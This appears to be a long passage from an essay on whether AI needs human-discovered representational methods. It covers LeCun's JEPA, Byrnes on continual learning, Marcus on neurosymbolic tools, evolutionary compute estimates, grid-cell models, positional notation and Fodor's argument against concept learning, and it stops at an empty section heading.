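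LeCun wants networks to learn what to leave out. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder $e$ turns each input into a representation, and a predictor $p$ tries to get from the representation of the present, $x$, to the representation of what comes next, $y$. In simplified form, training reduces

$$\lVert\, p(e(x)) - e(y)\,\rVert^2$$

Both parts train at the same time, so the encoder can drop any detail that the predictor can't predict. But the encoder can also reach zero error by giving the same output for every input, in which case the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and the main difficulty is preventing it while keeping as much information about the input as possible.

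If the predictor also receives an action, it becomes a world model, which estimates what will happen if the system takes that action. The system can then plan by searching for actions that lead to a desired result. LeCun thinks it should search over abstract representations. A pure language model doesn't search at all, he says, and writing many answers and picking the best is only a primitive form of search. He expects that human-like or better machine intelligence will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs".

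In LeCun's version, people supply the architecture and the objective, and the network finds the representations. This is a much more modest claim than the demand that people supply a theory of meaning, and Sutton's history of AI is much weaker evidence against it.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, thinks language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which he takes to be a learning algorithm. He offers the human cortex as proof that it exists. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes regards the whole as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. There are dozens of theories of what the layers do. Byrnes argues that if one of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a simulation that learned to see, talk and run a company, but the existing simulations are only toy models.

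Alexander used the same uniformity of the cortex to argue that existing networks might only need to grow. Both men may be right that one general learner is enough. They disagree about whether a transformer trained by backpropagation is that kind of learner, and the uniformity of the cortex is not evidence either way. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, suspected that language models lack an equivalent of the areas beneath the cortex, and that AGI will be a language model with "extra stuff" attached.

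Byrnes thinks people have to find only one thing, the right algorithm. A person learning to operate a new kind of robot improves within a few hours without needing a new brain design, and an AI with the right algorithm would learn robotics or industrial design in the same way. Byrnes guesses that it could train on something like one gaming graphics card, though he doesn't argue for this in the essay. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work. LeCun thinks the problem will need the whole scientific community, and dismisses claims that ten people working in secret could solve it within a few years.

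### The argument, premise by premise

These researchers disagree about what is missing, but most of their reasoning fits one pattern:

1. The capability requires a particular method, M.
2. Present objectives do not reward M, or present designs rarely reach it.
3. A search that could reach M has to start from a good guess at M.

If all three are true, the capability will stay missing until somebody makes the guess. It follows that a person must make it only if AI systems can't.

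**Does the capability require M?** Such claims have often been wrong, and Hofstadter was not the only one to misjudge chess. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an essay written shortly after ChatGPT came out, notes that many people expected superhuman play to require abstract ideas such as "controlling the centre", but searching through possible moves was enough. Pinker's example of intentions turned out much the same.

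The premise is easier to defend when M is defined vaguely. A system that knows who gave what to whom must have some way to bind people to roles, almost by definition. Smolensky's multiplied patterns and Wu and colleagues' trained network both do this without a table of explicit symbols. But a vague M weakens the third premise. If many different methods would do, a search can succeed by finding any of them, so it needs less of a guess. The argument works only if M means the same thing in every premise.

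In the essay on scaling, the best argument that present methods miss a capability concerns inductive bias. Suppose a network has to copy binary numbers, and each of its connections has its own separate weight. If it trains only on odd numbers, the last digit is always 1. The rule "copy every digit" fits this data, but so does "copy the others and end with 1". Nothing the network learns about one position carries over to the next, so training doesn't favour the first rule. Given 0110, the network may well answer 0111. Weights that would copy every digit exist, but training doesn't find them. A design that used the same weights at every position would favour the general rule, but somebody has to think of that design.

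Language models may also learn a patchwork of special cases, like a child who memorises how to multiply by 0, 1 and 11 and passes a test without understanding multiplication. Steady improvement with scale does not rule this out. The essay points out that a lookup table of all its training text would also keep getting better at predicting words, given enough data and storage, and nobody thinks such a table is a practical route to AGI. Scaling is a practical route only if the network learns the general method from a practical amount of data. The essay was written to collect arguments, none of which its author considered a strong refutation.

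A commenter replied that internet text includes logic, arithmetic and the analysis of experiments, so a network that has to predict the text is rewarded for learning them. The author answered that a huge collection of simple rules of thumb might predict the text just as well. The commenter also objected that most of the essay's arguments would prove that humans aren't generally intelligent either, since brains are made of neurons and people forget things too. The author replied that brains probably don't learn by the same procedure as artificial networks, and so may end up with different representations.

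In experiments on small networks, ordinary training was enough for Wu and colleagues' network but not for Bai and colleagues', so the second premise is true of some methods and false of others. Kövér and colleagues' work on parity helps to predict which methods it is true of, but only for a narrow class of problems.

Continual learning is a stronger case for the premise. Once a language model has finished training, its weights normally stay fixed. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) compares this to a form of amnesia, because the model loses everything it picked up in a conversation when the conversation ends. Byrnes (2026), in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that training on human behaviour can't fix this. A person who studies for months changes her brain. A model that imitated her would have to reproduce the effect of those changes with its activations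 alone.

Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it several textbooks on the subject and asking it to build on them. He predicts that it would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The model has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only so many of these steps in a row before it has to produce its next word. For the word after that, it works from the same books with the same weights.

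In the discussion that followed, another participant replied that written reasoning removes this limit. The model can work out what a matrix is, write itself a suitable explanation, and use it when it gets to eigenvectors. Training on reward could teach it to write better notes. Byrnes answered that these notes would just be another textbook. If no textbook can explain eigenvectors to the model within a single pass through its layers, he doubts that its own notes can. The other participant thought that such a text might exist, and that finding it could be slow and messy but possible, as human progress in mathematics was. Nobody had run the experiment, which would be a good test because the two sides predict different results.

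People are working on the gap. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) treats a model's weights as slow memory and a trainable part of its context as fast memory. The method needed up to three times fewer samples than reinforcement learning on the weights alone, and the model forgot less because its weights changed less. In February 2026, Sakana AI published a method in which one network produces weight changes for another directly from a document. Byrnes does not count this as real continual learning. If either method proves sufficient, people will have identified the gap and designed the remedy, and training will have filled in the details.

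Whether the search needs a good guess depends on whether part of M is useful without the rest. Suppose M consists of 20 yes-or-no design choices. If every correct choice improves the score a little, a search can settle them one at a time in about 20 comparisons. If the score improves only when all 20 are right, the search may have to try $2^{20}$ designs, or about a million, and each might require an expensive training run. Clune's example of breeding bacteria for high IQ scores is an extreme version of the second case.

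LeCun tells a similar story about the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built in the 1950s. It rested on the idea that a machine can solve any problem if it can search through candidate solutions and check each one. Its inventors didn't realise that most interesting problems have far too many candidates to search.

Byrnes thinks M is simple, but even a very short program can be hard to find by chance, since there are about $10^{30}$ different strings of 100 binary digits. He also notes that people were confused about causal inference for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. Evolution is the obvious counterexample to the third premise, since it produced brains without any guess, though it had a great deal of time.

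Byrnes expects language models to help find the new algorithm the way programming libraries and search engines help researchers now. His reason, given in March 2026, was that language models are very good with concepts from their training data but bad at inventing and using new ones. He cited reports that models fall back on familiar ideas when the work is innovative enough, and apparent agreement among mathematicians that models had not yet come up with useful new conceptual frames. Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly.

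LeCun expects AI systems to work like research students for a long time, with people telling them what to investigate. But he adds that students sometimes have a good idea their adviser missed, and a machine would only need to do the same here. The participant who disagreed with Byrnes about notes also argued that automating AI research may not take deep new concepts, because existing concepts allow so many improvements. That is a reasonable answer if M is a new combination of known ideas, but not if M is as foreign to current AI research as linear algebra would be to the model in the thought experiment.

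### Which failures went away

Marcus and Davis often made their case with simple questions that language models got wrong. Current models answer most short questions of that kind easily. They can also do other tasks that models of the period typically failed, such as reversing a long word or finding a way through a maze of about five places described in words, at least when they can write out their steps or run a program. Laboratories may have trained on some of the published examples, but the improvement extends to new questions.

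In 2019, Davis told AI Impacts that he would be impressed by a program that could read a basic story and answer questions about it, and by one that could do the same for a film. Language models now routinely do the first of these. Davis also said that startling progress on understanding would change his timeline. By his own test there has been some, although the field never made the turnaround he called for.

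Marcus set a harder test. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if "GPT-10" were just a bigger GPT-3 and could answer subtle questions about the characters in whole novels and films and tell people when to laugh. Probably no one will run this test as he wrote it, because laboratories now routinely add human feedback, written reasoning and tools, so none of their leading models is just a bigger GPT-3.

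AI systems still fail in several ways in 2026. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) notes that by default, a language model doesn't remember an earlier conversation on the same topic. Byrnes points to large private codebases, whose many interlocking quirks appear nowhere on the internet. LeCun adds that a system that seemed brilliant suddenly looks stupid when asked a rare or oddly worded question that no training example covered.

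Marcus now emphasizes reliability. In his 2025 essay for The New York Times, *How to Rethink A.I.*, he wrote that Grok 4 had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better, and that models still botched drawings because they didn't fully understand the concepts involved. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also report persistent problems with reliable symbolic reasoning in large models. Claims about reliability are harder to test than the earlier ones, because people can still collect plenty of bad examples from a model that is right 99% of the time.

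The old examples were mostly single questions that a person could answer in a minute. Several of the remaining failures appear only during longer work, when a system has to learn something new and retain it. This fits Byrnes's diagnosis better than Davis's, because the models handle the meaning of a sentence well enough, however they represent it, but are much worse at learning after training ends.

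### Who can claim the tools

A language model in 2026 usually comes with software that lets it run programs, search the web and save notes to files. People built this software, and both sides count it as evidence.

Marcus had foreseen the problem in 2022. He imagined a first AGI that was half language model and half Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. He wrote that the champions of language models might declare victory, and that he could too. He also said he would call it a paradigm shift if the field used language models as one component of a larger architecture, with a memory for storing and looking up symbolic propositions.

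By that standard, Marcus has a good case. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) made the claim for two models, and *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (Marcus, 2026) extended it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Leaked source code showed that Claude Code contains a 3,167-line pattern-matching component, which Marcus calls "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He infers that Anthropic didn't trust a language model alone to get the patterns right. At least one of his readers objected to calling this neurosymbolic. Nearly all software contains hand-written rules, so if any such rules around a network make it a hybrid, hardly any system in practical use has ever been purely neural.

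People on the other side see these systems as large networks with small additions. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* describes ChatGPT this way, and a commenter there concluded that minor additions can bring huge gains in capability. On this view, a code interpreter is another minor addition, and the network still does the difficult part.

Both can be right, as one example shows. When the essay appeared, a reader reported that ChatGPT got 1024 × 2047 badly wrong. A current model can write a one-line program, run it and report the answer, 2,096,128. The interpreter does the multiplication and keeps track of the variables, using methods that people worked out decades ago. The network recognises that the question calls for a calculation, writes the program and makes sense of the output, all of which it learned to do in training. The symbols are therefore in the interpreter, though most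 of what is new since 2022 is in the network.

Switching off a model's tools would show which failures return. If the model could still multiply correctly by reasoning in writing, the code interpreter would only be a convenience. If it failed, the network would lack a method that people had supplied from outside. Needing the interpreter would support Marcus's view that networks benefit from explicit symbols. But because the method is an old one, it would not support Davis's view that researchers must first discover how to represent meaning.

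External memory raises the same dispute, with more at stake. In 2022, Kurenkov thought the lack of it made a paradigm shift almost certain, but many systems now have some form of it. *When Memories Get Good* (2026) argues that making it work well requires no theoretical breakthrough. Its author suggests rewarding models both for writing useful notes and for understanding them later, while penalizing length so that the notes always fit into the model's context. The author had not yet tried this, and the notes could become too dense for people to read. Byrnes would object that notes can't replace changes to the weights, just as owning unread mathematics books doesn't make anyone a mathematician.

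## What evolution, learning and culture each gave the brain

Human brains can bind people to roles, nest one event inside another and hold memories for decades, and nobody designed them to do so. Clune, Alexander and Byrnes all rely on this fact, though they draw different conclusions from it. As an argument about AI, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Brains acquired their representational methods without a designer.
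2. Training an AI system resembles the process by which brains acquired them.
3. So training can give AI systems such methods too.

But "acquired" covers three processes. Evolution changed genes over hundreds of millions of years, learning changes the connections in one brain over one lifetime, and culture passes on methods that people worked out earlier. The argument holds only if training resembles the process that supplied the methods. If evolution gave brains their way of binding, for instance, the similarity between training a network and learning in childhood does little to support the argument.

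### The price of an existence proof

Evolution proves that a process without foresight can produce a mind. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) consider two ways to base a prediction about AI on this fact. One is to infer that a problem blind evolution solved can't be extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it too. This inference needs a separate reason to think engineers can solve problems of this kind, and anyone with a strong enough reason hardly needs the evolutionary argument. The other is to run evolution again on computers, and whether that is feasible depends on how much computing it would take.

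The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. She added up the activity of every nervous system since the first neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the sum. It takes about a billion years (rounded to $10^{16}$ seconds), an average animal with the computing power of a nematode worm, and $10^{21}$ animals alive at any time:

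$$10^{16}\ \text{s}\;\times\;10^{4}\ \text{operations/s per animal}\;\times\;10^{21}\ \text{animals}\;=\;10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

The research group Epoch AI gives the same figure as Cotra's median for this hypothesis, which she gave a weight of only 10%. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about $5\times10^{26}$ operations. Evolution therefore used about 200 trillion ($2\times10^{14}$) times as many. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a newer estimate, from the New York Times, of nearly $10^{27}$ operations for GPT-6 Astra, which would lower the ratio only to a little over 100 trillion.

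Other ways of counting give very different totals. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses a thermodynamic upper limit, reasoning that evolution cannot have done more useful computing than the available energy allowed. Ahuja and Schmidt lower that limit by assuming that living things turn energy into computing only as efficiently as a human body does. They also list a proposal to simulate the whole Earth down to its molecules.

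| Basis of the estimate | Operations | Multiple of Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, at the efficiency of a human body (Ahuja and Schmidt) | $2\times10^{40}$ | $4\times10^{13}$ |
| Activity of all nervous systems (Cotra) | $10^{41}$ | $2\times10^{14}$ |
| Energy, at the physical limit of efficiency (Erdil) | $10^{45}$ | $2\times10^{18}$ |
| Every molecule on Earth | $10^{60}$ | $2\times10^{33}$ |

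Engineers could leave out the wasteful parts of evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of evolution went into things like the arms race between immune systems and parasites, and that it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. They can't tell whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. However, Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the kind of environment that animals already had, which would raise the total.

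The computing power used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, training runs would reach $10^{41}$ operations in about 20 years, though money and electricity would surely run short first. Algorithms are also becoming more efficient. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that this efficiency has been growing by about 200% a year, while Cotra's forecast and a later update of it assumed about 30%. But people made most of these improvements, so the improvements are weak evidence that computing power can replace human ideas.

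### Whether the Earth was lucky

These calculations all assume that rerunning evolution would produce intelligence again. The existence of humans is weak evidence for that, because even if intelligence arose on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, anyone wondering how often it happens would live on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect, and it could undermine both routes from evolution to AI.

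Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. In one thought experiment, God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Someone who wakes up in one of the first ten rooms has to guess how the coin fell. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely. The self-indication assumption adds that one's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails then starts with a hundredfold advantage, which makes the final odds even.

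The self-indication assumption implies that intelligence almost certainly evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce so many more observers. Shulman and Bostrom show that even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable, someone who accepts the assumption should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence is not hard. Some people will see this as a reason to drop the assumption.

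Under the self-sampling assumption, the answer depends on biological evidence. Humans were bound to find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in other lineages. Yet octopuses, crows and elephants evolved complex learning, memory and tool use separately from humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Evolving these abilities therefore can't have been wildly improbable once nervous systems existed. But nervous systems themselves may have been improbable, and no other living species has reached a human level of intelligence. An octopus might also remember and plan by methods that would never scale up to human thought.

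The other evidence is timing. Suppose the path to intelligence includes $n$ hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the chance that the last one falls within the first fraction $x$ of the habitable period is about $x^n$. Humans appeared when the Earth's habitable period was roughly 80% over. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is $0.8^7$, or 21%. With a hundred, it is about two in ten billion, so a very large number of hard steps looks unlikely. The model also implies that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors split.

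Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this evidence weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) would weaken it further, because it suggests that there may have been no hard steps at all. Its lead author, Dan Mills, told Reuters that the transitions leading to humans may not have been unlikely in the time available, according to Smithsonian Magazine. If so, rerunning evolution would be likely to work, though it would take no less computation.

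### What fits in a genome

Whatever evolution gave the brain had to pass through the genome, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador showed in 2019 how narrow a passage that is. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. To pick out one target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need

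$$10^{11}\times10^{3}\times\log_2\!\big(10^{11}\big)\;\approx\;3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Genes must therefore supply general rules for growing connections instead of a list.

Zador thought AI researchers gave learning too much of the credit for what animals can do. Spiders hunt soon after hatching and colts walk within hours of birth, so compact rules can evidently build working circuits with little help from experience.

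The genome is too small to hold everything an adult knows, but it may have room for representational methods. A general way to bind fillers to roles might take up very little space, especially if the same small circuit repeats all over the cortex. For comparison, a programmer can define a transformer in a few hundred lines of code. Erdil puts the brain's whole training algorithm at much less than 100 megabytes, which is still enough space for many such methods.

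The comparison with other primates has a similar limit. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolved brains into a soup and counted the cell nuclei. She found that human brains have about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of that size. In rodents, by contrast, neurons get bigger as they become more numerous, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms. The human brain is therefore a scaled-up primate brain in its cell numbers, as Alexander's argument requires.

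But cell counts don't measure how the cells connect. Brain scans show that the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links the frontal and temporal lobes and matters for language, reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques. So the human brain has at least some new wiring, but nobody knows how much of human thought depends on it.

### Why evolved networks are often a tangle

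When researchers evolve small networks in computer simulations, the networks usually have no clear internal representations. Each part contributes a little to everything, so nobody can say what any single unit stands for. This is puzzling if brains got their methods from evolution.

One explanation is that selection acts only on what an animal does, so any wiring that produces the right behaviour will survive. Tangled wiring may even use fewer resources. But the wiring matters when the animal has to learn. If its food moves to a new place and one part of its brain represents where the food is, only that part has to change. In a tangled network, the same adjustment requires many small changes throughout, with only an occasional reward to guide them. Selection for fast learning should therefore favour brains whose parts match the parts of the world that vary.

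Simulations support this on a small scale. In one experiment, simulated agents searched for food. At each agent's birth, the experimenters scrambled the link between its neural network's outputs and its movements, so it had to learn which output produced which movement. These populations evolved compact circuits in which neurons specialised in particular choices, such as stepping forward or turning left, and the two halves of the visual field had mirror-image wiring. Agents that evolved with a fixed link, and so had nothing to learn, had diffuse circuits without this symmetry.

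In another experiment, agents had to predict a partner's actions, which depended on the partner's hidden state, a short string of bits. When the state stayed the same throughout an encounter, agents learned to predict well, but no part of their networks matched any single bit. When the state kept changing one bit at a time, agents evolved small sets of connections that each encoded one bit. The experimenters could read an agent's belief about that bit, and even alter it. To do well in the second task, an agent must not only learn about its partner but also use what it already knows to learn faster from the next observation.

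The agents and their worlds were tiny. People also chose the tasks, and the search space they set up included circuits that can change how other circuits learn, which standard backpropagation doesn't provide. But nobody told the networks to store bits separately. This suggests that networks can lack a method because the objective never made it useful, and that a person could fix that by changing the objective, without knowing what the method is. Training on text may already make such methods useful to some extent, since every new document has its own people and facts to track.

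### What experience does to a brain

Experiments by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and his colleagues are the classic evidence for how much experience can shape the cortex. They operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the relay station that normally passes sound to the cortex. The ferrets' auditory cortex then developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, arranged in a map like the one in visual cortex but less orderly.

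The ferrets could also use the cells to see. In another group, the researchers rewired one side of the brain. Using the normal side, they trained the ferrets to go to one spout when a light appeared and another when a sound played. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light.

So what a patch of cortex comes to represent depends heavily on its input. But auditory and visual cortex had much the same layers and cell types before the operation, and presumably much the same learning rules. The ferrets' auditory cortex acquired new content, detectors for lines, using a learning method it already had. Like Alexander's examples of plasticity, the experiment doesn't show where that method came from.

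Reading is more informative because the brain can't have evolved for it. The French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene explains it as neuronal recycling, in which learning to read takes over a patch of visual cortex on the left side of the brain that already handles fine shapes and has good connections to the language areas. Dehaene and colleagues scanned adults who had never learned to read, had learned late, or had learned at school. In better readers, this patch responded more strongly to text and slightly less to faces. The recycling also limits what culture can do. Scripts around the world use many of the same line junctions, such as T and L shapes, that help people recognise objects, so people seem to have settled on letters with shapes that the visual system could already recognise.

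In 2021, Hannagan and colleagues modelled the process with a neural network. They first trained it to classify photographs, then to recognise written words as well, whatever the font, size or case. A small group of units became specialised for words, and switching them off impaired reading much more than object recognition. Many of these units responded to a particular letter at a particular position, counted from the beginning or end of the word. This is a modest kind of binding, with the letter as filler and its position as role. The researchers supplied the architecture, words and labels, but the network developed this way of coding letters and positions through training.

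It is a good but narrow example of learning going beyond the content of a single word. A unit for "R in second place" works for only one letter in one position, whereas Smolensky's multiplication works for any filler.

### Grid cells

For a few years, grid cells looked like much stronger evidence that training finds the brain's methods. A grid cell is a neuron in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, that fires whenever an animal is at one of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Different cells have lattices with different spacings and offsets. Together the cells encode the animal's position, somewhat as the digits of a number encode its size. Animals can use grid cells to track their position by adding up their own movements, without looking at landmarks.

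In 2018, two groups trained recurrent networks to do this. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained networks to report their position from a series of speeds and directions. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained theirs to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire at one location, and head-direction cells. In both cases, some units developed regular, grid-like patterns of activity, including about a quarter of the units in the relevant layer of DeepMind's network. When DeepMind connected the network to an agent that learned from reward, the agent could find its way to goals and take shortcuts. It seemed that any system that learned to track its position would arrive at roughly the same solution as evolution.

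Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this in 2022 by training thousands of networks with different settings. Most learned to track their position, but few developed grids. Grids did not appear when the networks were trained to report a pair of coordinates or the activity of place cells with an ordinary bell-shaped response. They appeared reliably with an unusual target, in which each place cell is active at its preferred location and suppressed in a ring around it. The researchers set the width of this pattern by hand, and that width determined the spacing of the grid. They added that real place cells do not generally respond this way.

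Other researchers replied that a mathematical theory had already predicted which targets would produce grids, so failures with other targets were no surprise. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't restore the earlier conclusion, because the people who chose the targets knew what a grid cell looked like. In terms of the four questions about human input, their objective contained a good part of the answer.

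Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and colleagues later trained a network that formed grids of several sizes without being given its position. They trained it to keep the codes for different places apart and to produce the same code whenever different routes led to the same place. This objective is more natural, but the researchers arrived at it by studying what makes the brain's code a good one. The networks that failed to form grids could still track position, so they had gained the capability by some other method.

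### Methods that people invented and taught

Some of the most powerful ways people represent information came from culture rather than from evolution or ordinary learning. Writing, for example, is about 5,000 years old. People invented it independently only a few times, including in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica, and nearly everyone who can write learned it from someone who already could.

Positional notation is an even clearer case, because it is plainly a form of binding. In 407, the filler 4 goes with the role "hundreds" and the filler 7 with the role "ones":

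$$407 = 4\times10^2 + 0\times10^1 + 7\times10^0$$

In the decimal system, ten symbols are enough to write any whole number, and the same few rules for adding and carrying work in every column. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, and they have no columns. Babylonian scribes used a positional system based on 60 about 4,000 years ago, but it had no proper zero for most of its history. The decimal system with zero developed in India in the first millennium and reached Europe centuries later. Many excellent mathematicians, including Greek ones, never used it for everyday arithmetic.

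The history of positional notation supports both sides of the question. People began using it without any genetic change, so a learner can gain a new general method with its architecture unchanged, and the method can exist partly outside the head, on clay or paper. People also invented it without an outside designer. On the other hand, millions of capable learners failed to invent it over thousands of years, and a child won't invent it by counting sheep all day. It took a society that kept records, many generations of small changes, and then teaching.

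Language models start near the end of this process. Their training text contains positional notation, algebra, logic and programming, and explanations of how to use them. A model that learns long division from that text is more like a schoolchild than the scribes of Babylon, and its success is not evidence that it could have invented the method. In a small example, Bai and colleagues' networks failed at multiplication, and the first fix was to show them written steps that only make sense in positional notation. A fair comparison with the inventors would involve many AI systems that work for a long time, keep records, and build on one another's results.

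### Which part of AI development corresponds to evolution

Byrnes made the most direct attack on the analogy between evolution and AI training in 2021. He argued that evolution produced a genome containing a learning algorithm, which then runs for a lifetime. In AI, the counterpart of the genome is the code that researchers write, so evolution corresponds to the researchers and a training run corresponds to a childhood. If this is right, the fact that evolution found a good learning algorithm is no reason to expect a training run to find one.

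He also doubted that anybody would automate the evolutionary part from scratch, because of the compute required. By Erdil's figures, a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and 30 years is about a billion seconds, so 30 years of learning takes about $10^{24}$ operations. If a search had to run each candidate algorithm for that long to evaluate it, a million candidates would take $10^{30}$ operations, or 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. People who can think about why an algorithm failed should need far fewer attempts.

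Erdil accepts much the same division and draws an optimistic forecast from it. He lists four things that would be enough to match the brain at a task: its running speed, its $10^{24}$ operations of training, the data a person sees, and its training algorithm. He says AI developers already have the first three for most tasks, so they lack only the algorithm. He treats all the computing the field has ever used, between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ operations, as its search so far, and $10^{45}$ as the most the search could need. If every power of ten in between is equally likely to be enough, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is between 3 in 19 and 3 in 15, or about 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, but expects the true figure to be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing. However, the even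 spread over powers of ten reflects ignorance, and operations spent on running or enlarging existing models may contribute little to the search.

One reply to Byrnes is that training a large network does some of what evolution did for the brain, as well as what learning does. Zador thought so because an artificial network starts with almost none of the useful wiring an animal has at birth, so its training has to make up for both evolution and childhood. He suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as supervised learning. Language models give this view some support. When a prompt includes a few examples of an unfamiliar task, a model can often do the next example with no change to its weights. Nobody programmed that ability, so training must have produced a learner of some kind. Byrnes can answer that this learner is a poor substitute for the brain's, which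 brings the dispute back to his thought experiment about linear algebra.

A second reply is that Byrnes's division is right but people don't have to write the learning algorithms themselves. An outer search produced the simulated agents with hidden bits by shaping how an inner network learned, and Clune wants to do the same on a large scale. Research agents could also write learning algorithms as people do. They can read error messages, remember what failed and change several things at once for a reason, so they would have the advantages over evolution that Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to have. AI systems would then be doing the work that evolution did for the brain, and the relevant evidence would be the learning algorithms they have managed to write.

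## Whether a learner can gain a way of representing that it lacked

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that a learner cannot learn to represent anything it could not already express. If he was right, people determine everything a network could ever represent when they choose its architecture, and training only selects from those possibilities. The same limit would apply to an AI system that writes learning algorithms, because it has to write them in a language it already has.

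### Fodor's argument

Fodor made the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and again in a debate with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, published in 1980. According to *Fodor and the innateness of all (Basic) concepts*, Piaget thought that children form hypotheses by organising what they perceive, and change them when they turn out to be wrong. Fodor objected that this didn't explain where the concepts in the hypotheses came from.

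Suppose a psychologist shows someone a series of shapes and says which of them are "daxes". A dax is anything small or red. To learn this, the person must at some point consider the hypothesis that daxes are the things that are small or red, so she must already be able to think of smallness, redness and "or". The examples make her more confident of one hypothesis and less confident of others, but they don't give her any hypothesis she was unable to form. In premises:

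1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only if it can express it.
3. A learner that can express the right hypothesis can already express the concept.

It follows that learning cannot add to what a learner can express. Fodor concluded in the debate that theories of learning only "tell you how beliefs are fixed by experiences" (quoted in *nativism rationalism and empiricism*, 2014).

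Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare this to programming, where nobody can write a Python program that lets Python express something it couldn't express before. They point out that the argument also covers neural networks, since each possible setting of the weights amounts to a hypothesis about how to do the task.

Fodor later drew more extreme conclusions. In 1981 he argued that most concepts expressed by a single word can't be broken down into simpler ones, so they must be innate, including the concept of a carburettor. He added that he was not convinced himself. In 2008 he concluded that people can't learn even compound concepts such as "green or triangular". His 1975 argument about expressive power depends on neither claim and is the most relevant to machines.

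Fodor's argument applies only to learning. He allowed that a drug, a blow to the head or brain surgery might give someone a new concept. Adding a layer to a network would be a kind of surgery, so it could add expressive power. But if a program chooses which layer to add, it must first be able to express the options, so the argument applies to that program too. Yang objects to architecture search on much the same grounds, that people define the search space in advance.

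### Where critics think it goes wrong

Some critics reject the conclusion itself. Hilary Putnam argued that evolution couldn't have prepared the brain for every future invention, such as the carburettor. His point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show which premise is false.

The philosopher Jerry Samet denied the first premise. People learn to avoid a food or to shoot a basketball without testing hypotheses, so perhaps they learn concepts that way too, though he didn't explain how. In *Beyond the building blocks model*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) argue that several different processes can produce new basic concepts. They have suggested elsewhere that a child who first sees a dog notices an unfamiliar shape, creates a new mental symbol for things of that kind, and assumes that they share some hidden nature. She doesn't have to test a definition of "dog". This may well be right about children,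 but the argument still applies to neural networks. Backpropagation doesn't test hypotheses one at a time either, but it still can't learn a function that no setting of the weights computes.

David Landy and Robert Goldstone dispute how Fodor used the second premise. They agree that a learner must represent a hypothesis somehow, but think it can do so with pieces of perception that are not yet concepts. A defender of Fodor can reply that the pieces must still be able to express the result.

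Michael Deigan replies to the third premise. Some learners generate hypotheses at random, and might come up with the right one today but not again for years unless they store it under a label. Deigan thinks it is odd to say that such a learner had the concept all along, when it had no reliable way to call the concept to mind.

### How children learn what numbers mean

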